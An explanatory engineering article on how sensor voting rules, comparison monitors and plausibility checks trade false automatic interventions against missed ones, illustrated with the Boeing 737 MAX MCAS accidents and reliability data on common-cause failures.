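# Sensor voting and plausibility checks before automatic safety interventions

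## How one faulty sensor can trigger a dangerous automatic action

An automatic intervention is an action that a machine takes to prevent harm without waiting for its operator. For example, a car brakes when its software predicts a collision, or a chemical plant shuts down a reactor when the pressure passes a limit. Every such action depends on a measurement, and measurements are sometimes wrong. Engineers use sensor voting and plausibility checks to verify a measurement before the machine acts on it.

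An automatic safety system can make two kinds of error. A false intervention occurs when the system acts although there is no danger. Process engineers call this a spurious trip, and drivers call it phantom braking when their car brakes hard on an empty road. A missed intervention occurs when the danger is real and the system does not act. Requiring more evidence before the system acts reduces false interventions, but may delay a necessary one until it is too late. The harm a false intervention causes depends on what the system can do. An unnecessary plant shutdown usually costs money, whereas unnecessarily pushing an airliner's nose down at 5,000 feet can kill everyone on board.

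On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, one of the two sensors on the aircraft's nose gave a wrong value, and a flight-control function that relied on that sensor alone repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

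### From the vane to the tail

The sensor measures the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the air no longer follows the wing, lift drops sharply and the aircraft stalls. The 737 has one sensor on each side of the nose, a small vane that turns with the airflow.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, traces the signal from there. Each sensor contains two resolvers, devices that turn a shaft's position into an electrical signal, which measure the vane's rotation independently. One resolver feeds the stall-warning computer on that side. The other feeds an air data unit, which uses the angle to help calculate airspeed and altitude and also passes it to a flight control computer.

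That computer ran MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and Boeing's tests showed that they would probably worsen the handling at high angles of attack. Regulations do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. To correct the handling, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable tailplane, to push the nose down. It was a handling aid, not a stall-prevention system, but it acted automatically, against the pilot's pull, on a sensor reading that meant a stall might be near.

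MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at a time, a limit Boeing had raised from 0.6° during development. The stabilizer has only 4.2° of nose-down travel, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it all the way. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control yoke, but it started again if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they let go. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column cuts off nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

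The aircraft had two vanes and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the vane on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. A faulty left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next. Lion Air 610 was the first flight of the day, so the left computer was running MCAS.

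### Two flights

During the Lion Air takeoff roll, the left vane read about 21° higher than the right, and the difference persisted until the flight recording ended. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The airspeed and altitude calculations also used the wrong angle, so the two pilots' displays began to show different values. MCAS did not activate while the flaps were extended. When the crew retracted them about two minutes after liftoff, it trimmed the nose down for ten seconds.

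The captain trimmed the nose back up and briefly extended the flaps again. After the crew retracted them a second time, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet this way for several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo MCAS's nose-down trim. The pull on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, but the aircraft crashed about eleven minutes after takeoff.

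KNKT found that Boeing let such a powerful function depend on one vane because its safety assessment had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second of four grades of severity. The rating assumed that pilots would notice the activation and respond correctly within about three seconds. A "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and the rating did not require the detailed analyses that trace single failures through a system. The next grade up, "hazardous", allows one failure in ten million flight hours, which generally means taking the measurement from two sensors. In the simulator sessions behind the rating, Boeing moved the stabilizer by 0.6°, never by the full 2.5°, and did not simulate the wrong vane reading that would cause the movement.

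That last omission matters because the crew was in effect the second check on the vane, and the same faulty vane that triggered MCAS also gave them a shaking control column, conflicting speeds and altitudes, and a string of warnings to work through. Another crew had managed to handle the same faulty sensor on the same aircraft the evening before the accident. After twelve MCAS activations in a little under four minutes, they switched off the electric trim and went on to land in Jakarta. A third pilot in their cockpit had pointed out that the aircraft was diving.

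The Ethiopian vane failed differently. According to BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, both angle-of-attack values were normal through the takeoff roll and liftoff. Shortly afterwards, the left reading climbed to 74.5° while the right showed 15.3°, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, as cited by Flight Safety Foundation (2019). This 59° gap was nearly three times the Lion Air gap. The final report, as summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by the erroneous input. The Ethiopian investigators pointed to electrical defects as the cause of the sensor's failure, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) held that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane.

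### Flagged faults and undetected errors

The Lion Air aircraft had been having trouble with its left angle-of-attack sensor for weeks. There were two kinds of fault, which look similar in a maintenance log but have very different consequences.

The sensor fitted to the aircraft until 28 October had a broken connection in the coil of one resolver, which failed in the cold. Both the air data unit and the stall-warning computer monitor the resolver circuits, and when they detect a fault they stop using the signal and report it. On several flights between 26 and 28 October, amber flags replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings, and the maintenance computer stored a message that the angle-of-attack signal was out of range. The captain had to do without two basic instruments, but the fault could not make MCAS act on a false angle.

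An engineer in Denpasar then replaced the sensor with a used one that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had repaired a year earlier. The replacement read about 21° too high, and KNKT concluded that the error most likely arose during that repair. The company's test instrument had a switch with absolute and relative positions. In the relative position, the instrument subtracted a stored offset from the reading, so a technician could set the sensor wrongly while the display showed the right number. Investigators tried this on another sensor of the same type and introduced a 25° error into both resolvers at once. The tests required before a repaired sensor returns to service would not have revealed the error.

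In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Xtra Aerospace says that it disagrees with the findings of a separate enforcement case by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that the case does not show the company caused the accident.

The installation test was another chance to catch the error. After fitting a sensor, mechanics turn the vane to three positions and compare the readings with the expected values. When the NTSB and Boeing repeated this test with a sensor deliberately set 33° wrong, the error was immediately apparent. The engineer in Denpasar had not recorded his readings, and the photographs he supplied as evidence were of a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether the test had been successful.

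In flight, the replacement sensor appeared healthy. Its wiring was intact and its signal stayed within range. Its reading rose and fell with the true angle but was 21° too high. Comparing its two resolvers could not reveal the error, because a sensor set up this way has the same offset in both. The recorder shows no failure flag from the left air data unit on either of the last two flights. This is an undetected erroneous signal, meaning a wrong reading that the sensor system labels as valid. A bent vane produces the same kind of error, because the electronics measure the shaft's position correctly but cannot detect the bend.

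Cross-checking exists for this second kind of fault, the undetected erroneous signal. When the electronics flag a signal as bad, the software can ignore it, and the worst result for MCAS is that a real high angle of attack goes uncorrected. The software can detect an unflagged error only by comparing the signal with something outside that sensor.

The right vane on the MAX always provided a second reading to compare with the faulty one. Boeing's design included a message, AOA DISAGREE, for when the two differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. KNKT thinks the message would have led the Jakarta mechanics to the faulty sensor on the night before the accident, which seems right. It would not have stopped MCAS, because it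 was only a message.

Such errors are rare. Boeing counted 25 cases in 17 years, over more than 240 million flight hours, in which a 737's stick shaker went off during or just after takeoff, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. (Elsewhere the KNKT report gives 27.) The rate is about one in ten million hours, which is roughly the highest the rules allow for a "hazardous" failure, and the count leaves out anything that went wrong later in a flight. KNKT's own estimate for the MAX is higher, at one failure per million sensor hours, but it is based on a single event and so is weak evidence.

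### Four kinds of second opinion

The simplest remedy is to compare the sensor with a second one that measures the same quantity. Boeing chose this after the accidents, and MCAS now uses both vanes (FAA, 2020). If the two readings disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so the usual response is to reject both and switch the function off. The function is then unavailable if the aircraft approaches a stall, even though one vane is still reading correctly.

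A system with three or more sensors can use voting. It acts only if enough readings meet the threshold for action, or it uses the middle value, so one wildly wrong reading doesn't change the outcome and the function stays available. Voting goes wrong in a common-cause failure, when several sensors fail together for one reason, such as icing. Two vanes frozen at a harmless angle will outvote a third that correctly shows a dangerous one, and the protection stays off when the crew needs it.

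A plausibility check tests a reading against physics or other information about the flight, so it needs no additional sensor of the same type. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the replacement for the current MAX system, which contains five such tests. One checks that a vane reads near zero once the aircraft has gathered enough speed after takeoff, and a reading of 74.5° would plainly fail it. However, limits based on normal flying can reject a correct reading when the aircraft is in a state it almost never enters, which may be the emergency the protection was built for.

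The last option is to check one sensor against a sensor of a different kind, as when a car brakes only if its radar and its camera both detect an obstacle. Sensors that use different physical principles tend to fail for different reasons, so a metal sign that causes a false detection by the radar will probably not cause one by the camera. But either sensor can then prevent braking, even in conditions where it works badly. On a dark road, the radar may detect a pedestrian that the camera misses, and the car will not brake.

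## How voting rules trade false interventions against missed ones

A second sensor can make an automatic intervention more or less trustworthy, depending on what the system does when the two sensors disagree. If it acts when either sensor signals danger, it misses fewer dangers but intervenes wrongly more often. If it requires both, false interventions become rare, but one sensor that fails to detect a danger can prevent the system from intervening. Engineers write such rules as M-out-of-N, or MooN, meaning that the system acts only if at least M of its N channels signal danger. A channel is a sensor and the electronics that check whether its reading has passed the limit. A single sensor is 1oo1, either of two is 1oo2, both of two is 2oo2, and a majority of three is 2oo3.

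### The arithmetic of one decision

Suppose each channel calls for action with probability h when the danger is real and with probability f when there is none. These are its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose also that the channels err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. (This second assumption is much the weaker of the two, and it fails below.)

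Under 2oo2, both channels must call for an intervention, so their probabilities multiply, giving a detection rate of h² and a false-alarm rate of f². Squaring lowers both rates, but it reduces a small f by a much larger proportion than an h close to one. Under 1oo2, the system intervenes unless both channels stay silent, so its detection rate is 1 − (1 − h)² and its false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)².

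Under 2oo3, the system acts if all three channels signal a hazard, which has probability h³, or if exactly two do. The probability that a given pair signals and the third channel does not is h²(1 − h), and there are three possible pairs. The total is therefore h³ + 3h²(1 − h) = 3h² − 2h³. The same steps give 3f² − 2f³ for false alarms.

For example, suppose h = 0.95, f = 0.01, and one decision in 10,000 involves a real danger. A million decisions then contain 100 dangers.

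| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangers missed per million decisions | False interventions per million decisions | Share of interventions that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 5 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 2oo2 | 0.9025 | 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| 1oo2 | 0.9975 | 0.0199 | 0.25 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| 2oo3 | 0.993 | 0.0003 | 0.7 | 298 | 25% |

If a single sensor catches 95% of dangers and errs on 1% of harmless situations, about 99 of every 100 interventions it causes are false, because harmless situations outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to 1. Requiring two sensors to agree raises the share of genuine interventions to nearly half but doubles the number of missed dangers.

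The majority of three detects more than the single sensor and raises fewer false alarms. The gain in detection over one channel is h(1 − h)(2h − 1), which is positive whenever h is above one half. By the same algebra, the false-alarm rate falls whenever f is below one half. However, voting reduces detection when h is below one half. If fog cuts each channel's detection rate to 0.4, a majority vote lowers it further, to 0.35.

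### When the error is a broken part

Process engineers have used these rules for decades in the systems that shut down a chemical plant or an oil platform, but their calculation starts from equipment failures. A dangerous failure stops a channel from acting when it should, and a safe failure makes it act when it should not. In a circuit that trips when it loses power, for example, welded contacts are a dangerous failure and a broken wire is a safe one. From these failures, engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average chance that the protection will not work when a danger arises, and the spurious trip rate, which is the number of false interventions per hour.

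*Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from the safety-engineering consultancy Kenexis, gives figures for all four rules, based on one typical device. The last column here converts the trip rates into years.

| Rule | PFD | Spurious trips per hour | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.033 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.0014 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 years |
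| 2oo2 | 0.066 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 39,000 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0043 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 13,000 years |

The pattern matches the first table. Requiring both devices to agree almost eliminates spurious trips but doubles the chance of failing when needed. Letting either device act almost eliminates those failures but doubles spurious trips. 2oo3 does well on both measures, though it isn't the best on either.

The PFD figures come from reasoning about dangerous failures, which usually stay hidden until somebody tests the device. If such failures occur at a rate λ per hour and the tests are τ hours apart, the chance that a device has failed by t hours after its last test is roughly λt, which averages λτ/2 over the interval. A 1oo2 pair fails only if both devices have failed, with probability (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. A 2oo2 pair fails if either device has, which gives λτ. A 2oo3 group fails if any of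 its three pairs has, which gives (λτ)². Vatn (2022) derives the general formula in *TPK4120*, a set of university lecture notes on reliability, and the Kenexis figures fit it with λτ = 0.066.

Squaring the single device's average PFD gives (λτ)²/4 for the 1oo2 pair, which is too low. Two devices tested on the same day are both most likely to be broken just before the next test, so they are broken at the same time more often than this calculation assumes, even when nothing physical connects them. Vatn calculates that testing the second device halfway between tests of the first cuts the pair's PFD by 38%.

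Spurious trips depend on repair instead, because a safe failure is evident. If each device has safe failures at a rate λ_S, a 1oo2 pair trips at a rate of 2λ_S. A 2oo2 pair trips only if the second device fails before the first is repaired, so its rate is 2λ_S² multiplied by the repair time. For 2oo3 the factor is 6 instead of 2, because any of the three devices can fail first and either of the others can follow. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) sets out these formulas, and the published figures match them with a repair time of 72 hours. The very long intervals in the table therefore assume that a maintenance crew fixes the first failure within three days.

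A MooN group can lose up to N − M channels to dangerous failures and still act when needed, and it can receive up to M − 1 spurious calls without acting on them. For 2oo3, both limits are one. These limits are easy to get wrong for larger groups. Ye points out that a widely used industry report has the wrong spurious trip formula for 2oo4. The main process-safety standard, IEC 61511, requires engineers to set a maximum spurious trip rate but gives no formula for calculating the rate.

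The two versions of the arithmetic look alike but describe different errors. The first assumes that every sensor is healthy and the situation is ambiguous, so each decision brings a new chance of error. The second assumes that a working channel is always right and that errors come from broken parts, which stay broken until somebody finds them. A flame detector with a very low PFD can still raise a fire alarm because of sunlight. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, classify such events separately as false demands, a category that includes both reflected sunlight and real flames from a welder's torch. They add the rate of false demands directly to the trip rate, with no reduction for voting. That is sensible when the detectors are identical and face the same way, because the same reflection reaches all of them. A car can likewise brake for an overhead sign when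 every component is working, so a low equipment-failure rate does not rule out false interventions.

Spurious activation can be dangerous, although IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes it as a safe failure because it shuts the process plant down. Even in a plant, restarting afterwards is risky. Lundteigen and Rausand give the clearer counterexample of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a shutdown, and the Lion Air crew died from a failure that would count as safe under the standard.

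### Errors that channels share

The calculations so far assume that the channels err independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of each channel's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the other channel, such as low sun shining into both. With f = 0.01, these shared false alarms have probability 0.001. Each channel's other false alarms, with probability 0.009, are still independent, so they coincide with probability 0.009², or about 0.00008. The false-alarm rate for "both must agree" is the sum, about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 under full independence. If detection stays the same, the share of interventions that are genuine drops from 47% to about 8%.

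Adding sensors does not help much, because the false-alarm rate cannot fall below the shared 0.001 however many channels have to agree. With a tenth of errors in common, agreement can reduce false alarms at most tenfold. The difference between 2oo2 and 2oo3 also nearly disappears, at 0.0011 against 0.0012, so the stricter 2oo2 rule produces barely fewer false alarms but still misses more dangers.

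Under an either-one rule, by contrast, shared failures reduce the number of false interventions, because two false alarms that arrive together cause one intervention instead of two. This effect follows directly from the assumption that the failures are shared, although Lundteigen and Rausand call it "slightly odd" where it appears in one of their formulas.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 and that it is perhaps the most common way to model common-cause failures. The model splits a channel's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ. In the PFD formulas, the independent part replaces λ, and the common part adds a term βλτ/2, as if the whole group were one device with a failure rate of βλ.

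The Kenexis figures fit formulas that have no common-cause term. Adding a β of 10% raises the PFD of the 1oo2 pair from 0.0014 to about 0.0045. It has a larger effect on spurious trips, reducing the time between them from 39,000 years under 2oo2 and 13,000 years under 2oo3 to roughly 250 years for both. The longer intervals were never realistic, though a plant manager would be happy with 250 years.

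The basic model assumes that a common cause makes every channel fail. This is too pessimistic for a 1oo3 group, which survives if one channel does, and it doesn't account for 2oo3 failing as soon as any two channels do. Engineers therefore multiply β by a correction for the voting rule. The Norwegian PDS method uses 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2.0 for 2oo3, with 1oo2 as the baseline, while IEC 61508 uses 1.5 for 2oo3. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, applies the IEC correction to three pressure transmitters voting 2oo3. This raises β from 10% to 15% and the transmitters' combined PFD from 0.000236 to 0.000344. Common-cause failures already made up over nine-tenths of the first PFD figure, so independent transmitter failures hardly matter in that design.

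### How large is beta in practice?

Designers usually take β from a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions about topics such as physical separation, staff training and whether the channels use different technology, and it gives sensors a β between 1% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen complain that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary and that improving one or two answers often leaves β unchanged.

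Field data are scarce outside the nuclear industry. The best evidence for oil and gas comes from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), for which researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They spent three to five days at each site going through the records with the people who ran the equipment, looking for similar components that had failed from the same cause at about the same time. They counted dangerous failures that automatic self-tests had not caught.

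SINTEF suggests a β of 11% for pressure safety valves, 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for process transmitters and for gas and fire detectors, and 20% for fire dampers. It had assumed 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. The 61508 Association says engineers typically use the most conservative β values without proper evaluation. The most conservative value for a sensor on the IEC checklist is 10%, below the 15% SINTEF suggests for transmitters.

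These numbers depend on the method used to calculate them. For level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, the choice of method nearly doubles β. Of 54 dangerous failures, 13 occurred in three shared events, which involved nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%, while counting each event as a pair, whatever its size, gives 13%. A third method, which accounts for how many neighbouring transmitters could have failed, gives 18%, but the researchers had to assume that the transmitters came in groups of nine. The first two methods also count failures in separate safety functions as shared, even though such failures need not defeat any one vote.

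β also varies widely between sites. For shutdown valves, it ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another, and at one site every recorded dangerous failure of a fire damper had a shared cause. The next edition of the handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), draws on the same field study but gives 8% rather than 12% for shutdown valves. It seems safest to assume that β is around 10 or 15%, and possibly far higher at your plant.

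The nine level transmitters used a measuring principle that did not suit their tanks. Elsewhere, three pressure transmitters had their measuring range set the wrong way round, and another three, located near each other, had clogged tubing. Many shared failures began with a single decision applied to several devices. A second sensor of the same type, installed by the same technician from the same data sheet, gives little protection against a mistake in that decision.

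SINTEF's estimates are for dangerous failures. The β for false interventions could be higher or lower, because a cause that makes two valves stick open won't necessarily make them close by mistake. The estimates also don't cover software. VTT, the Finnish research centre, notes that analysts typically set β to 1 for identical software modules doing the same job. This means they assume that if one copy fails, the other does too, so the second adds no protection.

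### Choosing a rule by its costs

None of this settles which rule to use, because that depends on how bad each error is. Let C_false be the cost of a false intervention and C_miss the cost of a missed one, and let p be the probability of danger given what the sensors show. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

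p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The system should act at any probability above 1% if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false intervention, and above 50% if the two are equally harmful. C_miss is the harm that the intervention would have prevented, so it is smaller if a driver would probably have braked anyway.

Turning this into a voting rule means calculating p for each possible vote. In the worked example, the odds of danger start at 1 to 9,999. Each channel that calls for action multiplies them by h/f, which is 95, and each silent channel divides them by about 20.

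| Vote | Probability of danger | Acting pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 channels | 0.05% | 2,100 false interventions |
| 2 of 2 channels | 47% | 1.1 false interventions |
| 1 of 3 channels | 0.002% | 41,000 false interventions |
| 2 of 3 channels | 4.4% | 22 false interventions |
| 3 of 3 channels | 98.8% | 0.01 false interventions |

With two sensors, "both must agree" is the right rule when a miss is between 1.1 and 2,100 times as bad as a false intervention, and "either one" is right above that. With three sensors, the majority rule is right when the ratio is between 22 and 41,000, and below 22 the system should wait for all three to agree. The 25% in the first table is an average over unanimous votes, which are almost certainly genuine, and split votes, which almost certainly are not.

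These ranges are wide, which helps when the costs are uncertain. Suppose a needless plant shutdown costs $100,000 and the accident it guards against could cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. The ratio of the two costs is then between 100 and 10,000. With three sensors, 2oo3 is the best choice across that whole range, so a more precise estimate of the accident's cost isn't needed. With only two sensors, a more precise estimate is needed because the best choice changes from 2oo2 to 1oo2 within that range.

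The harm from a false intervention can be harder to estimate than the harm from a missed one, because it depends on how many false interventions there have already been. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust, and that they may then bypass the protection, temporarily or permanently. The trip that finally persuades someone to disable the system therefore loses a day's production and also leaves later dangers undetected. The rule above applies to each decision separately, so it omits that second harm. For a car, the harm depends on the surrounding traffic. Braking hard on an empty road may only startle the driver, but doing so in front of a lorry can cause a crash.

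Sometimes both errors could be fatal, as with an aircraft that pushes its own nose down near the ground. If the two errors are about equally harmful, the threshold for intervening is 50%. If either could be up to ten times as harmful as the other, the threshold could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. In the worked example, any threshold in that range leads to the same decision, which is to intervene on a unanimous vote (98.8%) but not on a split one (4.4%).

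But those probabilities assume independent errors. If a tenth of false alarms are common to all three sensors, the probability of danger after a unanimous vote is only about 8%, which is below the entire range, so the system should not act even then. An error in β can therefore change the decision even though a hundredfold uncertainty about costs did not. The base rate matters as much. If real dangers are ten times rarer than the designer thought, every cost ratio in the table rises roughly tenfold.

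When no affordable set of sensors can reach the threshold, the designer can lower it by making the action weaker. If Boeing had kept MCAS's original limit of 0.6° per activation instead of raising it to 2.5°, MCAS would have taken several times as many activations to use up the stabilizer's nose-down travel, and the crew would have had more time to recognise the fault and switch off the trim.

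## Comparing two sensors and switching off when they disagree

A comparison monitor is logic that compares two readings of the same quantity. If one angle-of-attack vane reads 5° and the other 26°, the monitor can detect a fault but cannot identify the faulty vane. The aircraft may be flying normally with one vane reading high, or it may be near a stall with the other stuck low. The monitor therefore rejects both readings and switches off whatever depends on them.

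Engineers call a system fail-passive if it stops acting after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps working correctly. A fail-passive system needs only two sensors, but a fail-operational one usually needs a third source to break the tie. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer, sets out this distinction in Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) and argues that doing nothing is safer than acting on bad data. That depends on the function, so a two-sensor design that switches itself off is acceptable only if doing nothing is safe enough. For example, a car would be lethal if its brakes stopped working whenever two pedal sensors disagreed.

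### Is the 737 MAX safe without MCAS?

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX did not meet the handling regulations without it. When the FAA invited comments on the redesign, relatives of people killed on Ethiopian Airlines 302 were among those who objected to switching MCAS off after a fault. The agency replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that set the conditions for the aircraft's return. An aircraft must meet every handling requirement when everything is working, but after a single failure it only needs to be able to continue flying and land safely. A twin-engine airliner, for example, must be able to land on one engine. Without MCAS, a pilot near a stall feels a lighter control column than the regulations allow, but can still push it forward to lower the nose.

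Tests support this. An FAA board compared the MAX with the older 737 in flight simulators. With MCAS not working, the board's pilots flew approaches to a stall at low, medium and high altitude, recovered from steep banks and escaped from windshear, and the board found no difference in how the two aircraft handled. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran its own flight tests, and its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) concluded that the aircraft needs MCAS to comply fully with the regulations but remains stable without it. EASA openly criticized Boeing's safety assessments, so its agreement on this point carries some weight.

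When a broken vane disables MCAS, the crew also has to deal with other problems, such as a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings. Boeing and the FAA therefore put four airline crews through realistic failures in a simulator, including a vane that read 40° wrong and a vane that sheared off during takeoff. Each crew flew at least four of the seven scenarios. The sample was small, but airline pilots from several countries later took part in a separate evaluation of the new procedures and training.

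The FAA also removed Speed Trim, the system that includes MCAS, from the list of items that may be broken when an airline dispatches an aircraft. If a sensor disagreement switches Speed Trim off in flight, mechanics must repair it before the next departure.

### The 5.5-degree comparison

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both vanes, with each reading labelled valid or invalid. As before, the label reflects only whether the electrical circuit is working.

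When both readings are labeled valid and the flaps are up, the computer compares them. It uses them if they differ by 5.5° or less. If the difference stays above 5.5° for a set time, the computer switches off MCAS and the rest of Speed Trim, which adjusts the stabilizer as airspeed changes in manual flight. Both stay off until the end of the flight.

The set time, called a persistence time, is how long a signal or disagreement must last before the system acts on it. It keeps a passing gust from disabling the function. The FAA describes it only as "a specified duration", but gives details of a similar timer in the same software. Each flight control computer checks the other's stabilizer commands against its own calculation and shuts the other out after one cumulative second of disagreement. A counter goes up while the two disagree and down while they agree, so brief, isolated disagreements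 do not add up to a shutout.

Two channels can disagree even when neither is faulty. During test flights of the new software, a warning light came on because the two computers were using different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software.

Boeing based the 5.5° limit on how far apart the readings from two working vanes can be. Each sensor has mechanical and electrical tolerances, and the vanes sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, where the airflow can differ briefly, for instance when the aircraft slips sideways. The limit has to exceed the sum of these differences, or the monitor would keep disabling a working system. It also has to be small enough to stop a wrong reading from triggering MCAS. The FAA gives this reasoning but doesn't state the individual tolerances or how often it expects a false disagreement.

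A limit of 15° would also have caught both accident faults, which were about 21° and 59°. The tighter limit therefore matters for smaller errors, but it also lets harmless differences disable MCAS more often. This does little harm because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The same reasoning supports keeping MCAS off for the rest of the flight. This prevents an intermittent fault from reactivating it with a bad reading, though a few seconds of false disagreement can disable it for hours.

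### Taking the middle value

Readings that pass the comparison go through one more step. The computer takes three numbers, which are the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output, and keeps the middle one. This is median selection with only two sensors:

new output = median(left, right, previous output)

The output starts at zero. In this example the right vane always reads 3° higher than the left as the aircraft's nose rises and then falls.

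| Left vane | Right vane | Previous output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 7° | 0° | 4° |
| 8° | 11° | 4° | 8° |
| 12° | 15° | 8° | 12° |
| 10° | 13° | 12° | 12° |
| 8° | 11° | 12° | 11° |
| 4° | 7° | 11° | 7° |

While the angle rises, the output follows the lower vane. When the angle starts to fall, the output stays where it is for a moment and then follows the higher vane down.

The median of the two vane readings and the previous output exceeds a threshold only if at least two of the three do. Before MCAS activates, the previous output is below the threshold, so both vane readings must be above it, which makes the rule a 2oo2 ("both must agree") vote. Once the output is above the threshold, it stays there until both readings have dropped below.

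Boeing added the median step to handle an oscillating vane. Suppose the left vane swings between 3° and 7° while the right holds steady at 5°. The two never differ by more than 2°, so the comparison monitor doesn't detect a fault. An average of the two would swing between 4° and 6°, but the median stays at 5°.

One commenter on the FAA's proposal suspected that the median step could diverge from the true value or start an oscillation of its own. It can't diverge, because the output always lies between the two current readings. The worry about oscillation was more reasonable, because the output pauses whenever the angle reverses, like a loose gear before its teeth meet again, and such slack can keep a control system oscillating. The FAA replied that it had analysed and tested the software with an oscillating input and that neither problem occurred.

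### What a low-reading vane costs

A rising output follows the lower vane, so a vane that reads too low delays MCAS when it is needed. Suppose MCAS should activate at angle T, and one vane reads low by d while the other is correct. The output is then the true angle minus d, so it reaches T only when the true angle is T + d. If the angle is rising at r degrees per second, MCAS activates d/r seconds late.

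Suppose the threshold is 12° (the real one varies with speed) and one vane reads 4° low. MCAS then activates at a true angle of 16°, which is two seconds late if the angle is rising at 2° per second. If the pilot's manoeuvre peaks at 15°, MCAS doesn't activate at all, although both sensors appear healthy and no light comes on. The comparison limits the error to 5.5°, so the delay at the same rate is at most 2.75 seconds.

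A vane that reads 4° too high has a milder effect. MCAS activates on time because the output follows the correct vane as the angle of attack rises. As the angle falls, the output follows the faulty vane, so MCAS resets late and is slower to remove its nose-down trim.

Another commenter pointed out that MCAS could operate when the two sensors' readings differed by up to 5.5°. The FAA replied that it had tested the aircraft with such differences and found it compliant and safe. It did not publish the activation delays it measured. Its conclusion is plausible, though, because an aircraft that is safe without MCAS should also be safe when MCAS activates late.

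The 5.5° limit applies only to the difference between the vanes, so the comparison can't detect an error that both share. It would miss both vanes reading 21° high, for example, or both reading 8° low, which would make MCAS activate 8° late. The FAA considers it very unlikely that two vanes would be damaged in the same way at the same time, and says that MCAS would then activate only once, which pilots can counter with the control column. This argument is convincing for bird strikes but less convincing for bad repairs, because one badly used test instrument could put the same offset into two sensors weeks apart. Maintenance checks protect against that. Collins, the sensor's manufacturer, added an independent final check to its repair manual, and airlines had to test both vanes on every MAX before it returned to service.

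### The accident signals in the new software

On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 21° too high from the takeoff roll on. The new comparison would have started when the crew retracted the flaps, which is also when MCAS first became able to act. If the true angle was 5° then, the computer would have had readings of 26° and 5° and a previous output of zero. The median is 5°, so MCAS would not have activated even while the persistence timer was running. When the timer ran out, the computer would have switched MCAS off, and extending and retracting the flaps again would not have re-enabled it.

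On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane jumped to 74.5° shortly after liftoff while the right read 15.3°. The median of these two readings and a previous output of zero is 15.3°. The flaps were still out then, so MCAS could not have acted anyway, and after they were retracted, the 59° difference between the vanes would have disabled it.

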